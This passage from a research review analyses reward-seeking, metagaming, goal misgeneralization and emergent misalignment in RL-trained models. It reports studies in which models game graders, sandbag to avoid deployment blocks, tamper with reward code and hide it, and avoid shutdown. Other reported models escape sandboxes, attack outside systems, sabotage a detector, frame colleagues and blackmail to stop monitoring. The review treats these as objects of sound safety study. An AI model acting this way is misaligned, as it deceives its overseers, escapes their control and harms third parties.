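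Metagaming became more common over the run in tests of both ability and alignment. Explicit reasoning about reward and searches of the environment for a grader also increased. In at least one test, this happened even though the model's reasoning did not get longer overall. Some of the metagaming was easy to miss because the model increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. In a separate comment, Schoen adds that the grader that models reason about doesn't seem to be a human authority. In many environments, models reason about a literal "grader" and look for it.

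Successful cheating remained very rare across the training environments during this part of the o3 run. Turner expected reward-seeking to depend on a model happening to find ways to exploit its reward, but Christiano and Finnveden thought that small everyday advantages from thinking about the grader could be enough. The run fits their view better, although nobody has measured those advantages directly.

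Training after the run, including alignment training, had mixed effects on metagaming. In the test about falsified reports, metagaming fell from 55% of samples to 3%, and misbehavior fell from 95% to under 1%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62% to 58%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the first test had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

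Text is also an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. This is better evidence than any quotation because it shows that the representation helped the model earn reward.

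Being aware of a test is different from wanting to pass it. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often an Olmo model's outputs stated that it was being evaluated. If vigji is right about Olmo 3, models in this family can become more aware of tests without giving more weight to the grader's wishes.

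### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

The toy model in *Physics of RL* develops a point that Turner also made. Many environments can reinforce thinking about reward, while a habit specific to one environment is reinforced only there. Reward-seeking could therefore become dominant even if it is rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

The model sorts episodes into those where the policy reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. Let q be the probability that it does, s its expected reward when it does, and h its expected reward when it relies on local habits. In a single environment,

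```
expected reward = q·s + (1 − q)·h
```

Each of q, s and h has its own logit, which I'll call z, x and y here only in the equations below. Following the gradient gives

```
dz/dt = q(1 − q)·(s − h)
dx/dt = a·q·s(1 − s)
dy/dt = b·(1 − q)·h(1 − h)
```

The first line is the same as the gradient on a choice to tamper, but with reward-seeking in place of tampering. The other two lines describe how each strategy improves with practice, in proportion to how often the policy uses it. The constants a and b set how quickly each strategy can be learned. Reward-seeking can win in one environment if it starts out earning more than the habits and they don't catch up too soon. It can also win if it starts out earning less, provided the policy gets better at it quickly enough.

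With N similar environments, progress in one carries over to the others. If a fraction c of each update transfers, the right-hand side of each equation is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)c, where c can differ among the three equations. If the tendency to reason about reward transfers completely and local habits don't transfer at all, the first equation speeds up by a factor of N and the third doesn't change.

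In this example, reward-seeking earns 0.9 throughout, the habits start at 0.5, and b is 1. The table shows how many environments are needed for reward-seeking to reach half of all episodes before the habits catch up.

| Starting rate of reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 30 |
| 0.2% | about 290 |
| 0.02% | about 2,850 |

A strategy that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments, because its early growth is proportional to q. If the policy also got better at reward-seeking with practice, the strategy would need fewer environments. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* finds a similar boundary in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differ in difficulty and in how much they resemble one another.

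The model makes the strong assumptions that every episode is either reward-seeking or not, that transfers add up linearly, and that getting better at a task by habit does nothing for a policy that reasons about reward. It also compares reward-seeking only with local habits. A general disposition to follow instructions would also transfer between environments, and reward-seeking has an advantage over it only where the grader departs from the instructions. The model therefore gives developers at least as much reason to worry about sloppy graders as about varied environments.

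The o3 results fit the model but don't test its main prediction, because the checkpoints differed in how much training they had and nobody compared varied training with uniform training. *Physics of RL* proposes making that comparison with small language models. Researchers would build environments where reasoning about reward leads to higher reward, set how often a language model reasons this way at the start, and check whether training on more environments lets such reasoning become dominant from a lower starting rate.

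Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a more general framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026). It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers measurements for comparing and testing them.

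The researchers verified the framework on several training setups and models. It is meant to help developers find the cause of a bad trait and intervene there. For example, the tampering rate of the coding agent with a forceful working style more than tripled because training favored large edits. A developer who saw only the rising rate might have spent weeks securing a grader that was already secure.

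### An end, a means or a habit

An agent can want a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or getting deployed. It can also have a habit of working out what is being graded and doing that, with no further goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a measure that doesn't separate wanting the score for its own sake from wanting it as a means, since both kinds of agent follow the grader as long as it matters to them.

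The results rule out the simplest kind of habit, because a model that had merely memorized a coding style wouldn't change it after learning something new about its grader. They don't rule out a broader habit. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues for describing language models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what a model does and that particular contexts can activate. "Find out what the grader rewards and do it" could be such a pattern, active in anything that looks like a coding task and inactive elsewhere.

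One o3 transcript looks a lot like a model pursuing reward. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray metadata referred to a grader that rewarded even ones. The checkpoint answered 4. It is hard to see what larger plan this could have served. However, the researchers picked the transcript for its clarity, so it is weak evidence of how common such behavior is.

Other evidence suggests o3 also cared about consequences beyond the score. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model learns that scoring too well on a set of questions will block its deployment. The released o3 deliberately did badly in 11% of samples, up from 2% before its later training, and it seems to have done at least some of this to avoid being blocked. An agent that valued only its test score would have answered correctly, unless it thought a hidden grader would reward wrong answers. OpenAI concludes that metagaming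 may be hard to classify definitively as an end or a means.

An experiment could in principle distinguish between a model that wants approval as a means, one that values approval itself, and one that complies out of habit. Researchers would first convince the model that a certain grader's verdicts don't affect its training, its deployment, or anything else it might care about. Kenton and colleagues make a similar change in their mouse example when they break the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. A model that wants approval as a means should then lose interest in it. If the model keeps complying, the researchers could make approval available only through an unfamiliar and laborious plan. A model that values approval might carry out that plan, but one acting out of habit probably wouldn't.

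Such experiments depend on models believing what researchers teach them. In the forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one commenter asks whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses it in training, so models haven't learned to distrust their own background knowledge.

### What reward-seeking changes for incentive claims

For an agent that seeks only reward, the training diagram and the learned-goal diagram are the same. So the more a policy seeks reward, the better the training diagram predicts its behavior and its incentive to tamper wherever there is a path through the grader.

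Real models seek reward to different degrees, and the late o3 checkpoint is much closer to a pure reward seeker than the earlier one. A developer could measure the grader gap before deciding how much weight to give the diagram. The measurement would have to use tasks like the ones the model will face, since Højmark and colleagues make no claims about settings they didn't test.

Even a perfect reward-seeker acts according to the causal diagram it believes is correct. The experiments changed what the models believed about the grader without changing any actual grader, and the models' behavior changed to match. Protecting the grader therefore changes a frozen policy's behavior only if the policy can learn about the protection and believes it is real.

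The prediction also weakens after release, when there may be no grader at all. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval such a model pursued is then undefined. The model might imagine a grader, treat the user or a monitor as one, or do something else, and the training diagram doesn't determine which. If it wanted approval only as a means to something else, it has no reason to keep pleasing graders that can no longer affect anything it cares about.

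Reward-seeking also makes mistakes in the diagram more serious, because the agent has a motive to look for paths that the developers left out. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. That alone doesn't prove that the model was seeking reward, but the exploits created a path from the secret tests to the model's decisions that a diagram of the task would probably have omitted.

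## Learned goals that fit the same rewards

A policy that doesn't seek reward can learn the wrong goal even when the grader makes no mistakes. If another outcome accompanied the reward throughout training, the policy may show goal misgeneralization in a new situation, competently pursuing that outcome and neglecting the intended one.

### Coins and shields

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and nothing else earned a reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin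 and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct in every training episode. But running to the right always led to the coin, so an agent whose only goal was to run right earned as much reward as one whose goal was to reach the coin.

Agents that ignore the coin still bump into it fairly often. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that the trained agent collected a randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

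Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was moving right or seeking the end wall. They made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the component that predicts reward, gave its highest scores to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those scores. The same reward had produced an actor and a critic that tracked different things, neither of which was the coin. Because the actor chooses the moves, "go right" is a better guess than "reach the wall" for the utility node of a learned-goal diagram.

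*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where the training rewards did contain evidence of the right goal. An agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around and shields are worth having, and let it play for 200 steps. By the later steps it had often destroyed all the monsters, but it went on collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

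The agent trained on short episodes was rewarded for collecting apples and never for collecting shields. It still learned to overvalue shields, because always preferring them worked well in short episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes experienced enough stretches without monsters to behave almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

Another agent in the same paper learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own reward. An agent that sought reward would have had a strong reason to stop following the bot.

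These are old results from small agents, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. The examples show that a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the rewards are correct, but not how often this happens.

### How often the goals must come apart

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies when such a small share is enough. In one of its environments, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The goals "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" require different behavior only in levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

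Suppose those levels make up a fraction α of training, and returns are on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that always goes to the corner scores at most α lower on average than the best policy. If training stops at some policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, that policy could be the corner-seeking one. With α at 1%, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return per episode by at most 0.01.

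In two of the three environments, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. Developers seem to have no safe percentage they could apply to a new task.

The proposed remedy concentrates training on the levels where the policy has the most *regret*, the gap between what it earns and what the best policy would earn. A corner-seeking policy has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on more of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. The versions they implemented were usually more robust than ordinary training, but still failed when levels that distinguish the two goals were too rare or regret was poorly estimated. The method also requires a correct reward in those levels, which developers often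 don't anticipate.

### Which goal a policy learns

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object with a particular color and shape in a maze. Most of the agents trained in two stages, usually with a different target in each. The researchers then had every agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24.

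Training never involved such choices, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. If we use some of an agent's choices between pairs of objects to calculate a single score for each object, the scores correctly predict which object it will choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. This makes it reasonable to describe these agents as having learned goals, at least in mazes.

The preferences also depended on the agents' history. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first target, even those the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about what was new in the second target. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what an agent preferred. Two agents can therefore have different goals even if their final stage of training had the same reward and the same training diagram.

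Predicting which feature a network will learn is hard. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than color. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on questions whose correct answer was A. The answer key was right, but the models learned to choose by position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the habit only unevenly.

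### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a name to all the goals that would explain a policy's behavior in training. They represent a goal as a list θ that assigns a reward to every state of the world. The *training-compatible goal set* is then

```
G_T = all θ such that, in every state visited during training,
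      the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under θ
```

In CoinRun, the goals that fit the training rewards include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The rewards don't directly limit how a goal values states that the agent never visited.

Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to argue that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown. They imagine an agent in a new state where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead to states it can keep returning to. In their proof, they swap the values of these unvisited states.

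Suppose a goal assigns a value of 10 to shutdown and values of 1 and 2 to two places where the agent could stay. The agent discounts the future by half at each step, so staying somewhere forever is worth twice as much as one visit. Staying in the better place is worth 4, which is less than 10, so the agent accepts shutdown. If we swap the value of shutdown with the value of either place, staying in that place is worth 20 and the agent avoids shutdown. None of these states occurred in training, so the swapped goals fit the training data as well as the original. There are six ways to assign the three values, and the agent accepts shutdown in two of them.

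If the agent can keep returning to any of n states and cares enough about the future, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With 99 such states, that is at least 99%.

The paper lists its assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal at all;
- training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
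- no state has a negative reward;
- the agent gives enough weight to the future;
- the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The random choice seems the least realistic of these. Brown and Young's agents valued new objects largely by the features those objects shared with old targets, and a coding agent probably extends its goal to new situations in a similar way. This could make shutdown avoidance more or less likely. An agent that values finished code has a reason to keep running, while one that learned to obey requests to stop may also obey an unfamiliar kind of request.

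*The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that the argument still rests on an idealization, because it assumes a training-compatible goal instead of an optimal agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds a limit on all such results. It proves that neither power nor any other goal useful to most agents can rank every set of options, so in many situations the tendency to seek power yields no prediction. According to the paper, predictions should be better where an agent has a chance at near-absolute power.

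### A protected grader and a green report

In the coding example with the protected grader, suppose the grader file in the repository, T, also produces a test report, V, that the agent can see. The report turns green if all ten tests pass. Suppose also that the agent could completely fix every bug in training and never rigged the file. Then the report was green whenever the agent earned the full reward of 10, and red otherwise.

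The training diagram has no path from the grader file or the report to the reward:

```
D → C → R
D → C → V
D → T → V
```

Now suppose the agent has learned the goal "the visible test report is green". The learned-goal diagram replaces the reward with a utility node, G, which is 1 if the report is green and 0 otherwise:

```
D → C → V → G
D → T → V → G
```

Theorem 18, the path criterion for incentives, also applies to this diagram. A path now leads from the agent's edits through the grader file T and the report to the agent's utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on both the file and the report. An incentive on the report would be harmless if the agent could affect the report only by improving the code, but the path through T lets the agent falsify it.

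After release, the agent meets a bug it can't fully fix:

| Edit | Tests the code really passes | Visible report | Utility under the learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | Red | 0 |
| Rigs the grader file | 2 | Green | 1 |

Rigging the file is optimal for this agent. If only T were changed to what the honest edit would have left, a genuine grader would run on the bad code, the report would be red, and the utility would fall to 0. This model therefore has the incentive that the diagram allows. Even so, training gave the agent no incentive to tamper.

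In 2022, Shah and colleagues imagined a more extreme version, in which a coding system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge" on its proposed changes. Writing useful code is the best way to get clicks until the system becomes capable enough to steal money and bribe people to click.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define this problem using causal influence diagrams. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if both have the same optimal policies throughout training. Suppose a training method might produce any policy that is optimal in training, and that in some new situation every policy optimal for the second goal performs very badly on the first. The method may then produce a policy that pursues the second goal in that situation. The result doesn't establish how likely this is.

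This definition is stricter than training compatibility, and the coding example satisfies only the latter. On a bug the agent can fix, an honest fix and a rigged file both turn the report green. The honest fix is therefore among the best actions for an agent that wants a green report, so that goal is compatible with training. But rigging the file without fixing the bug is also optimal for a green report, and it earns only 2 from the protected grader. The environment is therefore not ambiguous in Friedl and colleagues' sense, and an agent that tried rigging the file instead of fixing bugs would lose reward.

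Now suppose the developers also make the grader file read-only during training. Fixing the bug is then the only way to get a green report, so the two goals have the same optimal policies. Locking the file prevents tampering during training, but it also prevents any update that would have discouraged the goal of a green report. If the agent can write to the file after release, it may try to rig the grader for the first time then.

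### A condition that covers every compatible goal

Developers would need a stronger condition to extend "no incentive" from the training setup to the policy. The diagram of the situation after release must have no directed path from the agent's decision through T to any goal compatible with training.

It is very hard to change the reward so that it rules out every path from the file (T) to the agent's goal. If the file was read-only throughout training, even a goal that values a rigged file for its own sake is compatible with the rewards, because the agent never had the chance to act on that goal. The developers therefore have to remove the path from the agent to T. If the agent can't influence the file after release, it has no instrumental control incentive on it, whatever its goal is.

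That works for a grader file but not for a user's opinions or a manager's confidence in the product, because a useful assistant has to be able to affect both. For variables like these, developers need some reason to think the dangerous goals in the compatible set are unlikely. They should also include goals that are only nearly compatible, since under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, training can stop at a policy that gets slightly less reward because of its goal.

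Even developers who knew the goal might not be able to predict what the policy does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. It is then used for patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. Two causal models of the disease fit everything observed so far but favor opposite treatments. An observer who knows that the AI's goal is for its patients to do well still can't rule out either choice without knowing which model it has learned.

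### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model is a way to judge which goals training is likely to leave in place. It treats a policy as a collection of cognitive patterns. Some of these are *motivations*, which favor actions predicted to lead to a certain outcome. A motivation has *influence* to the extent that removing it would change what the policy does. Applying the model means identifying which motivations lead to behavior that increases their own influence.

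The causal graph is therefore drawn from the standpoint of a motivation, and it continues past the reward. For a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model, with the visible report added, it looks like this:

```
D → tests passed → reward → influence after release → long-term outcomes
D → reward-model score → reward
D → tests passed → visible report
D → grader file → visible report
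```

A motivation can aim at any of these outcomes. To estimate how strongly training selects for it, we ask whether successfully pursuing that outcome would also raise the reward and thereby the motivation's influence. For a green report, this depends on the agent's abilities. If the best way to get one is to write code that passes the tests, the motivation earns reward and gains influence. If the agent rigs the grader file instead of doing the work, it gets the green report but loses reward. Training can therefore strengthen this goal in a weak model and eliminate it in a stronger one, provided the stronger model discovers the trick during training.

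Three classes of motivation do as well as possible in the graph.

*Fitness-seekers* pursue influence itself or something that closely causes it, such as reward. Redwood Research describes other kinds besides reward-seekers. One pursues the *return* on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones usually counting for less. When developers give a single reward at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, this agent behaves like one that wants reward on the whole episode. Another kind wants to be the one doing the work after release and will give up reward for that.

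*Schemers* pursue something that influence makes possible, such as long-term power, and earn reward only as a means to it, as in deceptive alignment.

The third class consists of mixtures of narrower motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges. A coding agent might care about passing tests in some settings and about pleasing the reward model in others, and also have fixed habits such as always closing a bracket. If the mixture suits the training tasks, the agent earns as much reward as it would with motives from the other two classes. Its behavior after release depends heavily on what the mixture contains.

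Idealized versions of these agents all fix the bugs they meet in training. They can still differ elsewhere:

| What the agent pursues | Developers openly offer high reward for sabotaging the code | It can't fix a bug after release |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | Declines | Reports the failure |
| A green visible report | Declines if sabotage would turn the report red | Rigs the report |
| Reward on the episode | Accepts | Depends on whether it thinks something is grading it |
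| Influence after release | Declines, to avoid being withdrawn | Does what is most likely to keep it in use |
| Long-term power | Declines, for the same reason | Does the same, unless it sees a better route to power |

Redwood calls the offer in the middle column an *honest test*. It can expose a reward-seeker that believes the offer. It is much less useful against the last two agents, which decline just as a well-behaved agent would. Redwood warns that developers who keep training away whatever such tests expose may end up with the kinds of agent that the tests don't catch.

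The last two agents are hard to tell apart by their ordinary behavior. They act differently when power and influence conflict, for example when an agent could secretly copy its weights to an outside server but would risk being withdrawn.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers most fitness-seekers safer than schemers. All copies of a classic schemer work toward the same long-term goal, whereas a reward-seeking copy cares only about its own episode and would report another copy's misbehavior if that earned reward. Many fitness-seekers would also take few resources to satisfy. But they do good work only where somebody might check it, which is a serious problem if developers rely on them for safety research.

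### How likely each motive was to begin with

The graph doesn't determine which motivation a policy learns when several earn equal reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the remaining step to updating a prior. If fitness-seeking was three times as likely as scheming before training, and both earn the same reward, it is still three times as likely afterward. Geodesic's rich-get-richer result suggests that actual policy-gradient training may increase that ratio.

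There are arguments for each class. Simplicity favors fitness-seekers and schemers over a long list of habits. A schemer's extra reasoning about how reward serves its long-term goal never changes what it does in training, so training may remove that reasoning and leave a reward-seeker. Habits are quicker to act on than the goals of fitness-seekers or schemers, which favors mixtures. A vast number of long-term goals would lead an agent to scheme, which favors schemers. One commenter objects that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn, which seems right. Krakovna and Kramar's random choice of a goal has the same weakness.

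For language models, much of the prior comes from pretraining on human text. In Anthropic's persona selection model, a language model can simulate a huge range of characters, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. If this is roughly right, recognizably human motives start out more likely than motives that merely fit the reward. Developers also train on documents that describe the motives they intend, which may make those motives more likely too. But if the grader sometimes rewards disobeying instructions, acting on the intended motives gets less than the maximum reward, and longer training puts more pressure on those motives.

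Ordinary samples of behavior won't settle which prior is right. *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* recommends also examining a model's internal workings and running experiments that put its possible motives in conflict.

### What the selection model leaves out

The basic graph shows a single episode, followed by release. Real developers also test the trained model and retrain it if they dislike what they find, which gives motivations a second way to lose influence. An agent that accepts every honest offer of reward for sabotage may score perfectly in training but never reach users.

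A single episode also can't represent the order in which a policy learned things. If an agent tries a crude way of cheating early on and loses reward for it, it may never try the subtler version that would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model will be of little help if such accidents largely determine what an agent wants. In Brown and Young's mazes, the first target still shaped preferences after the second stage, which is some evidence that order matters.

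Reflection, the omission Mallen later stressed most, could matter especially after release. An agent that has always sought reward might find that nothing is grading it any more and start to consider what it wants instead. The selection graph doesn't predict where that would lead.

Learning may also continue after release. When one commenter asked how the model handles this, another suggested choosing a particular time and asking which motivations have influence then. That seems workable if the later learning resembles the earlier training. It is less clear what to do when copies of a model affect one another. Redwood describes how one copy could take up an ambitious goal, perhaps because somebody gave it an impossible task, and pass it on to other copies through shared memory or files. It therefore warns against assuming that a model's motives at the start of deployment will last. A learned-goal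 diagram that was accurate at release could be wrong a month later, even if the weights are the same.

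## Experiments where training incentives and learned behavior come apart

Researchers can check directly whether a model's behavior stays within what its training rewarded. They can train a model with known rewards and then give it a chance to do something those rewards never covered. They can also keep the rewards the same and change something else about the training, such as the wording of a prompt.

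### Tampering that training never rewarded

For Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first task rewarded the model for echoing a user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own code, in which it could change how its reward was computed, but they never trained it in this setting.

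The model that had learned to cheat tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 137 per 100,000, and hid the tampering seven times. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, made no attempt in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is very likely below 3 per 100,000.

The training diagram for these tasks has arrows from the model's decision to its flattery and to the checklist, and from each of those to the reward. It has no arrow from the decision to the reward code, because the model couldn't edit that code during training. Two of the four statements that "no incentive" can stand for were therefore true of the reward code, namely (a) that influencing it added nothing to any training reward and (b) that no update favored influencing it to raise the reward. Statement (c), that the trained policy would leave the code alone, was false. The final setting did contain a path from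 the decision through the code to a reward, but that reward was never used to update the model, so it can't have taught the model to tamper.

The researchers also tried to remove the behavior. Training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly change how often it tampered. Training it to stop flattering users reduced tampering substantially, though not to zero. The training diagram shows no connection between flattery and the reward code, so the connection must be inside the network, where shared weights can produce side effects of this kind.

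The researchers made tampering easier than usual by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a private scratchpad for planning, but it still tampered very rarely. They did not claim that the models in everyday use in 2024 would do the same.

A later Anthropic experiment used much more realistic training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, on 80 environments from the company's real training runs. All 80 allowed *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended. Models had already exploited some of them in real training, and quality reviews had found that the others were exploitable (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

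The researchers then tested the model, which they call Hacker-Opus, in simulations where another language model supplied the results of its actions. In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials, and attacked internal and outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked an outside company's systems even after describing them as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

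The model that Hacker-Opus started from never made an unauthorized attack in these tests. Several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree, so the exploitable environments are the most likely cause. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only source of such behavior, and Qi and colleagues call their conclusion about recent real incidents tentative.

In the training diagram for Hacker-Opus, every environment has a path from the model's decisions to the reward through some flaw in the task or its grading. Qi and colleagues describe the model's attacks on outside companies as a generalization from exploiting such flaws. If so, training never rewarded those attacks, and statement (c) fails for the companies' servers, as it did for the reward code in 2024.

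Statement (d), that such an attack would serve none of the policy's goals, is probably false as well. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misbehavior wouldn't have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or interest in reward beyond the current episode. This pattern looks like a much stronger form of the reward-seeking that OpenAI and Apollo Research measured in o3.

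Ordinary behavioral tests of alignment barely reveal the problem, according to the researchers. A model could therefore attack other companies' servers even though its developer had a correct training diagram and good test results.

Anthropic chose exploitable environments on purpose, so the experiment shows what poor quality control could lead to, not what training usually does. But the company has seen a milder version in a real training run. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The habit had spread from other environments whose prompts did include one.

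### The same rewards with different prompts

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. As expected, it learned to cheat, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of misbehavior leads to many other kinds.

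MacDiarmid and colleagues then varied the instructions about cheating in the training prompt. Some versions contained strict warnings against reward hacking and others allowed or encouraged it, but cheating earned reward in every version. Strict warnings led to far more misalignment, and permission to cheat greatly reduced it. Anthropic uses this kind of permission, called *inoculation prompting*, when training Claude, in case some reward hacks go undetected.

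In an independent replication, *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt described ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. The inoculated version added a statement that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case. The misalignment score is the average of ten measures, including how often the model fabricates evidence against a human colleague to expand its own role.

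| Training | Learned to cheat? | Misalignment score in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Hints about cheating | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Hints and an inoculation prompt | Yes | Similar to models that never learned to cheat |
| Documents approving of reward hacking, then hints | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The training diagram is the same in every row. The model's decision affects both the real quality of its code and whether it exploits the tests, and the tests determine the reward. The prompt's only link is an information link into the decision. Framing a colleague has no path to the reward, so (a) and (b) are equally true of it with and without inoculation. But the prompt strongly affects whether (c) is true. A developer who knew every reward in these runs still couldn't have predicted which model would be more likely to frame a colleague.

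The prompts do change which behavior accompanies the reward. A model strictly warned against cheating can get the reward only by disobeying its instructions, while a model given permission can cheat and still obey. Disobedience never causes the reward, so in Sober's terms the strict prompt leads to selection *of* disobedience without selection *for* it. This could explain why a model learns to ignore instructions about tests, but not why the same model would also frame a colleague.

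One explanation is that the model already associates cheating with other bad behavior, and that permission breaks this link. Jose and Stastny tested whether they could break it before reinforcement learning by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed convinced, since it spoke well of reward hacking when questioned directly, kept to this view in debates, and approved more of its own cheating. Yet after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents (last row of the table).

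The documents themselves caused some of the misalignment. Even before reinforcement learning, they made the model more willing to use blackmail to stop a planned monitoring system. But the model became much more misaligned once it learned to cheat, and leaving out the blackmail test doesn't change the overall result.

In another test, the documents linked reward hacking to ethical stances that the model had not associated with it before. Models that then learned to reward hack adopted those stances. So the documents could add a new association but couldn't override an old one, at least at this scale. Asking a model what it thinks of reward hacking would have misled a developer about what was going to happen.

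Inoculation may also hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on examples of bad behavior rather than with rewards. Inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if its meaning was the opposite. Training on a model's own outputs, or including its reasoning, usually weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

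A version of GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when a prompt asked it to put its answer in a Python template. After MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to repair their model with human feedback, it similarly behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks.

### Planted hacks and other models

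MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model how to cheat, and it is hard to know how much of the resulting misalignment came from telling it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In some runs, the prompt described the hacks but asked the model not to use them. In others, the researchers taught the model about the hacks beforehand by training it on about 70,000 synthetic documents.

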